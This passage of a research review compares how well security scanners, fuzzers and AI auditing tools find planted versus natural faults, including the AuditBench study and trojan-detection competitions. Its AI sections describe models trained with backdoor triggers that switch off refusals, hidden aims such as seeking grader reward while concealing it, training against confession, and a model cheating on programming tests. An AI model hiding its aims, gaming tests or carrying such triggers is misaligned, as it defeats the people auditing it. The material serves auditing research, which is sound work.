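Contrast, whose maker had been criticized for how it promoted the benchmark, ranked first on the invented flaws and last on the real ones. The different measures used in the two columns can't explain this gap, because Contrast's F1 of 84.4% on the invented flaws requires a recall of at least 73%, and its recall on the real vulnerabilities was 0.6%. Horusec found the most real vulnerabilities, at 12.7%, but its F1 on the OWASP Benchmark was less than half that of a tool that flagged everything. Together, the seven tools found 48 of the 165 real vulnerabilities, or 29%.

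The tools' order on the OWASP Benchmark is almost unrelated to their order on the real vulnerabilities (the rank correlation is about −0.05). But this result depends heavily on Contrast. Without it, the correlation rises to about 0.5, which is weak evidence with only six tools. The evidence for the fall in detection rates is much stronger than the evidence that the rankings are unrelated.

The last column applies the same check as Juliet's pairs to real code, and it gives reason to doubt some of the hits. SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs still reported 16 of the 17 vulnerabilities it had detected after programmers repaired them, so it was probably reacting to the general look of the code. If we count only alarms that disappeared after the repair, it keeps only one vulnerability and falls from second place to fifth. Horusec keeps 15 and CodeQL six.

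Li and colleagues then examined the 117 vulnerabilities that every tool had missed. In at least 77% of cases, a tool had a rule for that type of weakness, but the rule was too simple. About 15% were flaws that static analysis generally struggles to find, including some that let an attacker exhaust a computer's memory. Few were missed because the tools lacked a relevant rule.

A path traversal flaw lets an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder. CodeQL and SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs caught every invented case but only about one in six of the real ones. In a typical invented case from OWASP, text from a visitor goes straight into a file name a few lines later. In one real case, one function partly cleans the text and stores it, and another function uses it later. To find that flaw, a tool has to follow the data between the two functions and recognise that the cleaning was inadequate.

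The two test sets also cover different types of weakness. The real vulnerabilities belong to 37 types, compared with 11 in the OWASP Benchmark. Many of the vulnerabilities Horusec found involved unsafe handling of XML files, which the OWASP Benchmark does not include. A good tool can score badly on planted faults because the test leaves out the types of weakness it detects best.

The set of real vulnerabilities has its own biases, and it is small enough for one project to change the results noticeably. The widely used library jackson-databind accounts for 38 of the 165 vulnerabilities, and no tool found any of those 38. Without that library, the tools' combined recall would rise from 29% to 38%, which is still low.

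Scores on planted faults do sometimes predict performance on real ones. *A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024) found no significant difference between tools' performance on invented and real flaws. Most flaws in both test sets appeared as recognisable patterns in how an app used sensitive functions of the phone's software, and a tool that could match those patterns did well on both. This suggests that planted faults predict real performance when finding either kind takes the same ability, which was not true of the Java path-traversal cases.

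### Planted and natural bugs under fuzzing

The largest comparison of fuzzers is *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2021), which tested eight fuzzers on the four LAVA-M programs and on 16 programs from Rode0day, a bug-finding competition that used planted bugs. The experiments took more than 83 years of processor time. The fuzzers found 828 of the 978 bugs planted in the Rode0day programs. The same programs also contained at least 50 publicly reported natural bugs, and the fuzzers found none of them.

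The zero is partly a result of how the experiment was set up. Most of the natural bugs cause no visible crash without an extra memory checker, which the researchers had left off because planted bugs don't need it. Another 17, in the network tool tcpdump, were in code that runs only with command-line options the experiment did not use, so no fuzzer could have reached them.

The program *file* gives a fairer comparison. It had four known natural bugs, two of which could be detected without a memory checker. The fuzzers found none of the four bugs, even though they ran all but 13 of the 1,831 blocks of code involved in triggering them. In a later experiment, improved versions of two fuzzers occasionally found three of the four, so most of the natural bugs were hard but not impossible to find.

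Bundt and colleagues traced much of the difference to where the bugs were. They defined a program's main path as the code that fuzzers typically reach within an hour. In the three programs with known natural bugs, 172 of the 204 planted bugs were on that path or one step from it. A fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside the main path to trigger the two natural bugs in *file* that could be detected without a memory checker.

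This is because LAVA places bugs along the path the program took on an ordinary input, which lets it prove that each bug works. One Rode0day program had its bugs just beyond the code that earlier fuzzing had reached, and the fuzzers found one of 97. But those bugs came without inputs that trigger them, so some may be impossible to trigger. A tester who wants faults in hard-to-reach parts of a program has to accept less certainty that the faults are real or find another way to prove it.

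The natural bugs may also have been unusually hard to find. *file* had been under continuous automated testing for years, so its easy bugs were probably gone. In untested software, natural bugs might be as easy to find as planted ones. A newly built AI application may be more like untested software, at least in its first weeks.

The study also does not show whether planted bugs rank fuzzers correctly. QSYM, a fuzzer that calculates what input would satisfy the conditions in a program's code, did best overall on the planted bugs. But every fuzzer scored zero on the natural bugs, so there was no second ranking to compare.

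### How LAVA's public test set wore out

In 2016, Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues tested a fuzzer and a tool that solves for inputs mathematically on the four programs in LAVA-M. Given five hours per program, the tools together found 41 of the 2,265 bugs, or 1.8%. That figure depends mostly on one program, *who*, which contains 2,136 of the bugs. In the other three programs, the tools found 23 of 129, or 18%.

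Five years later, Bundt and colleagues found that several fuzzers could detect most of the LAVA-M bugs within two hours, and many of them in about a minute. They concluded that researchers should stop using LAVA-M to evaluate fuzzers.

Some of this was real progress, since methods like QSYM's also help on ordinary programs. But LAVA's bugs could also be found with a shortcut. Each one is triggered by a four-byte constant, which a fuzzer has about a one in four billion chance of guessing at random. The program compares its input with this constant, so the constant has to appear in the program. Bundt and colleagues copied all the constants out of each Rode0day program and gave the list to AFL, an older fuzzer. AFL found 15 of 861 bugs without the list and 655 with it.

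Later versions of LAVA made bugs harder to trigger by requiring three input values to satisfy an equation. Several fuzzers got around this by setting two of the values to zero or one, which made the equation easy to solve. Even the harder Rode0day bugs typically took only about three hours to find.

The LAVA team expected a fixed test set to become outdated, so *Large-Scale Automated Vulnerability Addition and the Search for Truth* (2016) proposed giving developers new sets of unknown bugs on demand, with automatic marking. New bugs stop developers from memorising the answers, but the list of constants would work just as well on a new set made by the same method, so testers also have to vary how the faults work.

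### What planted faults are good for

Bundt and colleagues rejected the conclusion that planted bugs are useless. One of LAVA's developers argued in *How to add a million bugs to a program* (2016) that without planted bugs, users often have no good way to measure what a tool misses. A tester can calculate a tool's recall exactly for the planted bugs.

Planted faults also let a tester change one thing at a time. Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues made a smaller test set in which most bugs differed in how many values of a four-byte number would trigger them. The table shows the share of bugs each tool found within five hours.

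| Values that trigger the bug | Fuzzer | Tool that solves for inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 8% |
| 128 | 0% | 0% |
| 16,384 | 9% | 9% |
| About 2 million | 79% | 21% |
| About 268 million | 75% | 0% |

The fuzzer finds values by chance, so it does far better when many values trigger the bug. The other tool calculates a value directly, and its results show no such trend. Each row has only 10 to 14 bugs, so small differences mean little, but the fuzzer's jump from 9% to 79% is clear. This effect would have been harder to see with natural bugs, because they differ from one another in many ways at once.

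However, the recall figure is exact only for the intended faults. LAVA sometimes created extra bugs by accident, and the tools under test found some of them, so the team had to remove these bugs and repeat the runs. LAVA also plants only one broad kind of fault, memory-handling errors, and its developers doubted that it could ever plant mistakes in a program's logic or cryptography. A recall of 80% on LAVA bugs therefore doesn't show how well a tool finds logic or cryptography mistakes.

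Measuring false alarms requires more than a list of planted bugs. Juliet and the OWASP Benchmark include safe cases for this purpose. In a large real program with planted bugs, an alarm that matches none of them may be false, or it may point to a natural flaw that nobody knew about. A tester can check a fuzzer's alarm by rerunning the input, but Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues saw no way to check a static analyser's alarms without a lot of manual work. For red-teaming tools, an oracle can check the alarms.

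### Code scanners in 2026

*RealVuln* (Pellew and Raza, 2026) compared 15 scanners on 26 Python web applications. Three were conventional static analysers, ten were general-purpose language models that could search and read the code, and two were specialised AI security products. Pellew and Raza develop one of the specialised products, Kolega.Dev, which came first on their main measure. They disclose their involvement and have published the answer key, the scoring software and every scanner's output so others can check the result.

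The answer key lists 676 flaws and 120 traps, which are pieces of code that look dangerous but are safe. Although the paper's title describes the code as real-world, developers put the flaws in these applications on purpose, for teaching and hacking competitions. The applications have about 20,000 lines of code in total, or roughly one flaw every 30 lines. Ordinary software has far fewer flaws per line, so the scanners' precision would probably be lower there.

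The table shows eight of the 15 scanners.

| Scanner | Type | Recall | Precision | F1 | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kolega.Dev | Specialised AI | 80.9% | 38.8% | 52.4 | 73.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General model | 49.8% | 78.5% | 60.9 | 51.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General model | 49.1% | 77.4% | 60.1 | 51.0 |
| Grok 4.20 Reasoning | General model | 26.3% | 92.7% | 41.0 | 28.4 |
| Semgrep | Static analyser | 17.5% | 20.5% | 18.9 | 17.7 |
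| Snyk Code | Static analyser | 16.7% | 28.2% | 21.0 | 17.4 |
| SecLab Taskflow Agent | Specialised AI | 7.7% | 60.5% | 13.7 | 8.4 |
| SonarQube | Static analyser | 6.5% | 61.1% | 11.8 | 7.1 |

F3 is a version of F1 that gives recall nine times the weight of precision. Pellew and Raza chose it because a missed flaw can lead to a break-in, while a false alarm takes some of an analyst's time. For the same reason, they object to how the OWASP score subtracts the false-positive rate from recall, which gives both kinds of error equal weight.

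Which tool ranks first depends on the measure. Kolega.Dev leads on F3 but comes sixth on F1, behind five general models. Based on the published rates, it found roughly 210 more flaws than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised about 770 more false alarms, or between three and four for each extra flaw. That might be acceptable to a bank but not to a small team with nobody to sort through the alarms.

Pellew and Raza's results support only part of their claim that specialised products beat general models, and general models beat static analysers, on every measure. All ten general models beat all three static analysers on both F1 and F3. But five general models beat Kolega.Dev, a specialised product, on F1, and all ten beat the other specialised product, GitHub's SecLab Taskflow Agent, on every measure. The Taskflow Agent misses most of the flaws because it examines only three to five kinds of threat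 per application.

Semgrep and SonarQube also appeared in the study by Li and colleagues. Semgrep's F1 was 79.8% on the OWASP Benchmark and 18.9% on RealVuln, and SonarQube's was 27.0% and 11.8%. The programming languages and tool versions also differed, so the test cases are only part of the explanation. But a buyer would get a very different impression of Semgrep depending on which score they saw.

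The general models may have had an unfair advantage. All 26 applications are public, and Pellew and Raza think it likely that at least some were in the models' training data. A model trained on a tutorial about an application's flaws can report them without analysing the code. Pellew and Raza point out that memorising which files have flaws would not help a model avoid the traps, but its recall could still be inflated. They plan to add applications published after the models' training ended. That would remove the advantage for the models they tested, but later models may have been trained on those applications too.

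## Planted faults in AI models

Researchers can plant faults in AI models too, but they have to train the faults in because a model's behaviour doesn't come from code they can edit.

### How researchers plant a weakness

Developers usually change a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a smaller set of chosen examples. To plant a weakness, researchers add examples of the unwanted behaviour to that set. If the behaviour appears only in examples that contain a certain phrase, the model learns to produce it only when the phrase is present. The phrase is called a trigger, and the link between the phrase and the behaviour is called a trojan or backdoor. Researchers call a model with a weakness planted for study a model organism, a term borrowed from biology.

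The tester's task depends on the kind of fault the researchers planted. A trigger is a specific input that makes the model misbehave, so the tester can check a suspected one by trying it. A behaviour such as flattering every user isn't tied to a single input, and someone has to decide whether a finding like "too agreeable" is close enough to count. A hidden aim is harder still to identify, because the tester sees only actions that might serve it. If a model has learned to make users emotionally attached to it, a warm reply about someone's vegetable garden may serve that aim or may just be polite.

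### From image triggers to hidden aims

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted 12 triggers in a model that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. For one, they pasted a smiley face onto a few training photos and labelled those photos as bullfrogs. The trained model then classified almost any photo with the smiley as a bullfrog. Nine tools generated pictures meant to reveal each trigger, and 100 people per tool tried to identify the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would have been right 12.5% of the time, and people averaged no more than 50% with any single tool. The three best tools all built on a method that Casper had helped develop.

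The researchers warned that planted triggers may be much easier to find than real bugs, because this kind of training creates an unusually strong link. Their pasted pictures worked at least 92% of the time, while everyday objects such as a fork, which they considered the most realistic triggers, worked 31% to 43% of the time.

A 2024 competition used the same benchmark. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reported a new record but found that helping people identify triggers reliably was still hard. Specialists could do better than survey participants. *TextCAVs* (2024) came third, and its developers used it to identify all four of the competition's secret triggers.

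For the 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge, the organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a language model, ten for each of 100 harmful outputs. Entrants received all the outputs but the triggers for only 20, and had to reconstruct the other triggers. One score measured how well the submitted triggers produced the harmful outputs, and another measured how closely their wording matched the planted triggers (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models*, 2024). Entrants did far better on the first score. The best results on the second were about 0.17, compared with 0.14 for random sampling, according to *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026).

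Entrants had found many inputs that produced the harmful outputs but that nobody had planted. Such a finding would count as wrong under an answer key, but a model's owner would want to know about it. Researchers in TrojAI, a US intelligence community research programme, met the same problem. In their *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues describe "natural" trojans, which arise when a model learns a shortcut from its training data, such as associating cows with grass. They also found that detection methods that worked on image models often failed on language models.

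A second language-model competition used five copies of LLaMA 2, each with a different planted phrase that switched off its refusals. It received 12 valid entries (Rando, Croce and colleagues, 2024, *Competition Report*). One entrant recovered one phrase exactly and another apart from its final exclamation mark. But the top two teams had compared the five copies and looked for the word fragments whose internal representation differed most. Testers are unlikely to have a set of near-identical models in practice. Like the constants that revealed LAVA's bugs, this shortcut came from how the faults were planted.

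In 2025, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from the automated grader used in its training, and to conceal this aim. Four teams of people who did not know the aim then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four found it. An exercise like this is hard to repeat because people who have learned the answer can't take part again.

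### What AuditBench tested

AuditBench, released in February 2026, replaces the human teams with an AI agent, so researchers can repeat the test as often as they like. It consists of 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, are obvious, while others are subtle or appear only in certain situations. One model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only praise to users who say they work at Anthropic.

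Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other set on 40,000 invented documents about a fictional model called PRISM-4 that behaved this way, and in later tests they told each of these models that it was PRISM-4.

Many of the models then admitted to the behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. The researchers therefore trained them not to confess, again in two ways. The milder method used only examples of replies that did not reveal the behaviour. The stronger method also used confessions as examples of what to avoid.

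The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target and set the target's instructions, and in 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had an extra tool. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it had to list ten guesses about the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if a judge model decided that any guess matched it. The agent investigated every model 16 times with each set-up.

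| Tool added to ordinary chat | What the tool does | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | The target continues many pieces of plain text | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | The target writes the user's side of many conversations | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | The target continues many replies that already have an opening | 51.6% |
| None | | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without scaffolding | The agent has to write every input itself | 34.5–35.0% |
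| Petri | The agent can read conversations from an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | The tool changes the target's internal state to favour honest replies | 22.3% |

"Scaffolded" means another model writes up to 100 inputs at a time. The techniques are the same with and without scaffolding, so the gain of 17 to 23 points came from automating their use.

The five tools that examine or alter the target's internal workings averaged higher than chat alone on some models and lower on others. On models trained on documents and given the milder training against confession, they averaged 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models given the stronger training, they averaged three to four points below chat alone.

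### How training changed the difficulty

How the researchers trained a model mattered about as much as which tool the agent used. Averaged over all set-ups, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs against the easiest group, which had learned from documents and received the milder training against confession. It succeeded on 22.2% against the hardest group, which had learned from demonstrations and received the stronger training. In the hardest group, no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the 12 made the results worse.

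Scaffolded text completion, the winning tool, owes its lead to the models trained on documents. It succeeded on 86.6% and 82.6% of runs in the two document-trained groups, so its overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the demonstration-trained models. The tool asks a model to continue plain text, which suits a model trained on 40,000 plain-text descriptions of its own fault. Models are rarely trained on descriptions of their real weaknesses, so 31% is probably a better guide to how the tool would perform on those weaknesses.

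The choice of behaviours also affected the ranking. Petri scored below chat alone overall, but the agent detected a model that agreed with users' mistakes in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 with chat alone. For a model that withheld help to protect animals, the agent succeeded in 37 runs with Petri and 60 without it. Petri could have ranked above chat alone if more of the 14 behaviours had been like the first.

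### Good evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested each tool without the agent. They gave its output directly to a model and asked for ten guesses at the behaviour, and separately checked whether individual outputs contained strong evidence of it. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to help the agent, a problem the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

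The agent sometimes didn't use the tool it was given. For example, in two thirds of the runs where it had text completion without scaffolding, it never tried it. Other tools distracted the agent. When it could read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target only about a third as often as usual, and in half of these runs it used its questions to follow up ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering often made models claim faults they didn't have, which the agent then investigated.

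In other runs, the agent saw good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that passed only the visible tests. A tool that reads the model's internal activity showed signs of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code. A red-teaming tool that uses an attacking model could misread evidence in the same way, so a good set of attacks doesn't guarantee a good tool.

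### What the AuditBench scores leave out

AuditBench doesn't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, the auditing agent knows it is looking for one, and it isn't penalised if nine of its ten guesses are wrong. A company testing its own model doesn't know whether there is anything to find. Adding models with no planted behaviour would show how often the agent reports a behaviour that isn't there.

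The researchers also tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may have raised the tools' scores on the groups those models belong to. The three best techniques require control over the raw text that the target receives, which a developer has but a stranger typing into the online shop's chat window does not. The 13 set-ups included none of the tools in the 2024 study or GreyZone, so AuditBench doesn't show how those tools would rank.

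### Is the planted fault really there?

Planting a fault in a model can have unintended side effects. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from their first set of models and found that in 20.3% of them, the target continued past the end of its reply and invented the user's next message. Nearly all these cases came from models with the stronger training against confession. The cause was an error in the training data, where about 11% of the pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's reply. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated every experiment. The figures above come from the corrected models.

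The opposite problem is a fault that hardly shows. Sheshadri and colleagues had checked that each model displayed its behaviour more strongly than the original Llama, but they set no minimum. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) needed models with a clear fault to test a new detection method, so they set two criteria in advance. On prompts designed to trigger the behaviour, the model had to show it more than half the time. It also had to show it more often than the unmodified model, with the lower end of the 95% interval for the difference above 20 percentage points.

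They applied these criteria to 13 AuditBench models, and seven passed. The six that failed were supposed to flatter users, agree with users' mistakes, promote themselves, favour Russia's interests, hide messages about AI welfare in synthetic data, and write scoring rules that an AI could exploit. The tested models were smaller versions built on Qwen3-14B, which Sheshadri and colleagues had released alongside the Llama models, so the result doesn't directly apply to the models behind AuditBench's main scores.

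The test doesn't show whether the models or the trigger prompts were at fault, but there are reasons to suspect the prompts and the scoring in several cases:

- The judge scored one reply to one prompt. Petri's success with the model that agrees with users' mistakes suggests that longer conversations bring this behaviour out better.
- The model that favours Russia should do so only subtly, but the judge looked for a conclusion that clearly supported Russian positions.
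- Flattery is common in ordinary models. If the original model already praised weak work 85% of the time, even a model that always did so would lead by only 15 points and fail the second criterion.

There is also some evidence that the training may have had a weaker effect on the smaller model. The AuditBench agent reliably detected flattery and self-promotion through chat alone in larger Llama versions that had the same training. Running the same prompts on both sizes would help distinguish between the two explanations.

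Until somebody does this, a low score on the smaller models is hard to interpret. If six of the 13 faults were absent, a perfect tool could score only 54%, and a tool that scored 40% would have found about three quarters of the faults that existed.

Planting a fault can also damage the rest of the model. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) argues that testers should check whether the model has kept its other abilities and still writes naturally. It describes a released model with a hidden rule for deciding whether to buy a car. Training had taught the model to answer only "yes" or "no", and it gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who questions this model will learn little, but only because the model has lost the ability to explain itself.

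Planting a fault can damage a model's other abilities, but this damage doesn't always make the fault harder to find. Wang and colleagues planted biases about patients' sex, age or race in medical models. Models with the racial bias gave more clues to it when they had kept more medical knowledge, while models with the bias about sex gave fewer clues when they had kept more conversational ability. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues found that three retrained models had kept about 95% of the original's ability to follow instructions, although they sometimes made up facts or went off topic.

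### Weaknesses trained into a model

Testers can train a model to have at least one known fault and compare it with a matching control that lacks the fault, which lets them measure both missed faults and false alarms. Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when their instructions said that nobody would review the replies. Ten attacks drew out the bad behaviour at about the same rate from these models as from five matching controls. A tester who had no controls and didn't know about the faults could easily have taken this as a sign that the five models were safe.

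A tool's recall on such models may depend on the training recipe. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, used seven training methods to plant three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in small models. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, tools that read a model's internal workings found the quirk much more easily in some versions than in others. The quirk was often harder to find when the researchers blended it into the model's original training data, which they consider more realistic than adding it afterwards. It was usually much harder to find in models that learned it by imitating another model.

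High recall on trained-in behaviours is therefore weak evidence that a tool will find weaknesses nobody planted. Failure to find a planted fault is more informative if the fault is strong and the tool had a fair chance to trigger it. Most evidence on training methods comes from tools that examine a model's internals, and tools that only send messages might be less sensitive to the training method.

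### Rules set up in an application

The online shop could plant a fault without training a model. In a test copy of its assistant, the team could remove the check that an order belongs to the customer asking about it, then confirm that a stranger can get a customer's address. A second copy that keeps the check would be the control. An oracle can verify every result. The team can also vary how many steps an attack needs, which would show whether a tool fails to find the fault or to exploit it.

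GreyZone's scenarios have rules and oracles but no confirmed faults. In the 14 scenarios where every tool failed, nobody has shown that an attack within the permitted limits could succeed. One working attack per scenario, found by any means and withheld from the tools, would show that the tools had missed a real fault.

Testers can also plant a behaviour by writing it into the assistant's instructions, which works even on a rented model but is less precise. When Szablewski and colleagues tried this, the quirk appeared in up to 12.5% of replies on unrelated subjects, compared with at most 1% in the trained models, so a tool could come across it by accident.

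Results from planted application faults should apply fairly well to similar mistakes in similar applications, since a missing permission check is the same fault whether a developer left it out by accident or on purpose. These results provide little evidence about flaws in the model's own judgement, or about kinds of mistake the testers didn't think to plant.

### Past failures in old model versions

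A third option is to keep old models that are known to have failed in real use or in earlier tests. These are the AI counterpart of Magma's reinserted bugs. Nobody planted the faults, so they arose in a realistic way. Testers need downloadable models for this, because they can't keep a copy of a rented one.

Kane and colleagues used two such failures to test their detection method, which trains a small, randomly chosen share of a model's adjustable weights on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour. If the model already has a hidden tendency to behave that way, it should pick up the behaviour faster. An earlier search had found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code when it hasn't, but had found no prompts that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs, despite more than 900,000 attempts at each. After training on 5% of the weights, the model's score for false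 claims about running code reached 64% of the level from full training, while the scores for the other two behaviours stayed at zero.

The method also distinguished the original Qwen model from all seven AuditBench models that had passed the screening, so it worked on both planted and natural weaknesses. But the screening had removed the models with less visible faults, and the second natural failure, a tendency of Google's Gemma 3 27B to express distress, was already partly visible before the extra training. The tester must also know which behaviour to look for, and Kane and colleagues did not establish how often the method raises false alarms or misses faults.

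Old failures can show whether a tool would have caught a problem that really occurred, but not what share of all problems it catches, because the list contains only what earlier testers found. This limited list favours tools that work like the ones used before, and an attacking model's training data may have included descriptions of the failure. Newer models may also fail in different ways, so an old model version is most useful for checking that a tool hasn't become worse at finding familiar problems.

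None of these studies ranked several tools on both planted and natural faults, as Li and colleagues did for Java analysers. Without such a comparison, we can't reliably tell whether the tool that finds the most planted faults in AI models would also find the most natural ones.

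## How far tools find the same flaws

A company that doubts one tool's recall can run a second, but how much this helps depends on the overlap, the share of findings that the tools have in common. If each of two tools finds half of a target's flaws, together they may find anywhere from half to all of them. Static analysers have tended to overlap very little, while the four red-teaming tools in GreyZone overlapped heavily. Much of that difference comes from how the researchers set up the tests and counted the findings.

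### Little agreement among Java tools

In *A Comparison of Bug Finding Tools for Java* (2004), Rutar, Almazan and Foster ran four static analysers on five mid-sized programs. The table gives the total number of warnings and the numbers for three kinds of mistake.

| Kind of warning | ESC/Java | FindBugs | JLint | PMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All kinds | 27,469 | 1,388 | 11,138 | 5,288 |
| Parts of a program that run at once and interfere | 126 | 122 | 8,883 | 0 |
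| Use of an object that may not exist | 9,120 | 18 | 449 | No check |
| Position outside a list | 1,810 | No check | 264 | No check |

Even tools that looked for the same kind of mistake often flagged different places. ESC/Java treats almost any object as possibly missing unless the programmer adds notes to the contrary, and the researchers added none. FindBugs gives no warning in some cases where its analysis is uncertain. The gap between ESC/Java's 9,120 warnings and FindBugs's 18 therefore reflects how readily each tool warns, and is little evidence of how many bugs the programs had.

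Rutar and colleagues found correlations of only 0.15 to 0.33 between the numbers of warnings that FindBugs, JLint and PMD gave for each class (a unit of Java code). They had expected the tools to agree at least on which parts of a program were troublesome. They could check only a few dozen warnings by hand, so the study doesn't show how many of the same real bugs the tools found.

In *How Many of All Bugs Do We Find?* (2018), Habib and Pradel avoided this problem by starting from 594 known bugs that programmers had fixed in 15 Java projects. They ran Error Prone, Infer and SpotBugs on the code from before each fix. They kept a warning as a candidate if it was on a line that the fix changed or if it disappeared after the fix. This reduced 5,247 warnings to 153, which they read one by one.

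Together, the three tools found 27 of the 594 bugs, or less than 5%. Of these 27, 23 appeared in the results of only one tool, four appeared in the results of two, and none appeared in all three. In a random sample of 20 missed bugs, 14 were unrelated to any pattern the tools check for. In one case, a programmer had forgotten a special case in a calculation, which a tool could not detect without information about the calculation's purpose.

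### What low overlap can mean

Tools may find few of the same flaws because they have different strengths. Lenarduzzi, Lujan and colleagues (2021), in *A Critical Comparison on Six Static Analysis Tools*, found little to no agreement when they compared the tools line by line on Java projects. But one of the six, CheckStyle, enforces style conventions, and another, Better Code Hub, rates how well code is organised. These two are unlikely to report the same problems as Coverity Scan, which looks for defects such as memory corruption. A team that cares only about security would gain little from adding CheckStyle or Better Code Hub.

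In other cases, one tool is worse at the same job. Both PMD and FindBugs check for a well-known faulty way of setting up data shared by several parts of a program. FindBugs found three genuine cases in the 2004 test programs, while PMD found none because its check missed the pattern when other code was mixed in with it.

False alarms also lower the overlap. If two tools find the same 20 flaws and each raises 80 false alarms of its own, they share 20 of 180 different reports, or 11%, although they agree completely about the real flaws. False-alarm rates this high do occur. Lenarduzzi and colleagues found that 18% to 86% of warnings were correct, depending on the tool.

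Finally, tools can describe one flaw in different ways. In several cases in the 2004 study, JLint reported a single deadlock risk repeatedly, sometimes several hundred times. (In a deadlock, two parts of a program wait for each other forever.) *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers* (Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner) describes a function that may miscalculate how much memory a piece of text needs. None of the six analysers tested flagged the line with the miscalculation, but three raised a total of six alarms on later lines where it could do damage. Matching these alarms by line and label gives four findings, none shared by all three analysers, while matching them by function gives one finding that all three share.

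Overlap was much higher in a small test where Rutar and colleagues knew which programs were faulty. They used 16 short programs, eight of which contained a deadlock. A fifth tool, Bandera, which could not run on the larger programs, found all eight. ESC/Java warned of deadlocks in the same eight and in one sound program, and JLint flagged five of the eight. The programs came with Bandera and may have suited it, but the result shows how much agreement can rise when the fault is known and results are counted by program.

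Overlap should also be compared with chance. The three tools Habib and Pradel tested made 31 detections, counting a bug twice if two tools found it. If each tool had picked its bugs independently from the 594, with every bug equally likely, the tools would probably have shared at most one. They shared four, which is still very little overlap but more than chance would predict, probably because some bugs are easier than others for any such tool to find.

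### The cost of combining analysers

To measure what extra tools add, Lipp and colleagues ran five free analysers and one commercial analyser on 27 real C and C++ programs with 192 publicly reported vulnerabilities. The combinations that found the most vulnerabilities contained five of the six analysers.

| What counts as a detection | Best single analyser | Best combination | Extra vulnerabilities |
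|---|---|---|---|
| Any alarm in an affected function | 53% | 70% | 34 |
| An alarm of the right broad type in an affected function | 30% | 43% | 24 |
| Alarms of the right broad type in every affected function | 20% | 31% | 21 |

The gain is therefore 11 to 17 percentage points. The paper's summaries give the number of extra vulnerabilities, 21 to 34, as percentage points.

The combinations also flagged roughly 8,300 more functions, about 15% of the programs' 55,203. For each extra vulnerability found, there were between about 240 and 390 extra functions to inspect. Some of the gain in the table's first row would have come by chance, because any alarm in the right function counts. The best analyser missed 90 vulnerabilities, and flagging another 8,300 functions at random would probably have caught at least 14 of them. The gains in the other two rows are better evidence that the analysers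 complement each other, because the alarm also had to name the right type of flaw.

A tool's score when used alone did not predict how useful it would be in a combination. Infer, Cppcheck and CodeChecker found the fewest vulnerabilities alone, yet most of the best combinations included them. The best combination of free analysers always found at least as many vulnerabilities as the commercial product.

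Part of the gain may come from technical failures. CodeQL ran for more than two weeks on a group of programs called Binutils without producing results, so Lipp and colleagues counted it as finding none of the 59 vulnerabilities there. Another analyser that found some of those 59 would seem to complement CodeQL, even if a working CodeQL would have found them too.

### Why the GreyZone tools overlap so much

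Zhou and colleagues count a scenario as covered if a tool succeeds in at least one of its three runs. PyRIT and Dreadnode each covered 15 of the 46 scenarios, Promptfoo covered 14 and DeepTeam 12. Together, the four tools covered 18. The table compares these results with the Java study.

| | Java study | GreyZone |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | 3 | 4 |
| Known bugs or scenarios | 594 | 46 |
| Successes by at least one tool | 27 | 18 |
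| By exactly one tool | 23 | 4 |
| By exactly two tools | 4 | 2 |
| By every tool | 0 | 12 |

A common measure of overlap divides the number of findings two tools share by the number that at least one of them made. PyRIT and Dreadnode shared 13 scenarios and covered 17 between them, an overlap of 76%. The figures for the other pairs range from 71% to 86%. This measure treats both tools alike, but a buyer usually starts with one of them. PyRIT covered every scenario that DeepTeam did, so a PyRIT user would gain none by adding DeepTeam, but a DeepTeam user would gain three by adding PyRIT.

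The overlap is far above chance. If all scenarios were equally hard and the tools succeeded independently, we would expect all four tools to cover the same scenario less than once in the whole benchmark, but they did so 12 times. In seven of those scenarios, all 12 runs succeeded, so some attacks were evidently easy for any tool. These seven account for 84 of the 134 successes in the study. Easy scenarios don't fully explain the overlap, however, because leaving out the seven reduces the overlap between PyRIT and Dreadnode only to 60%.

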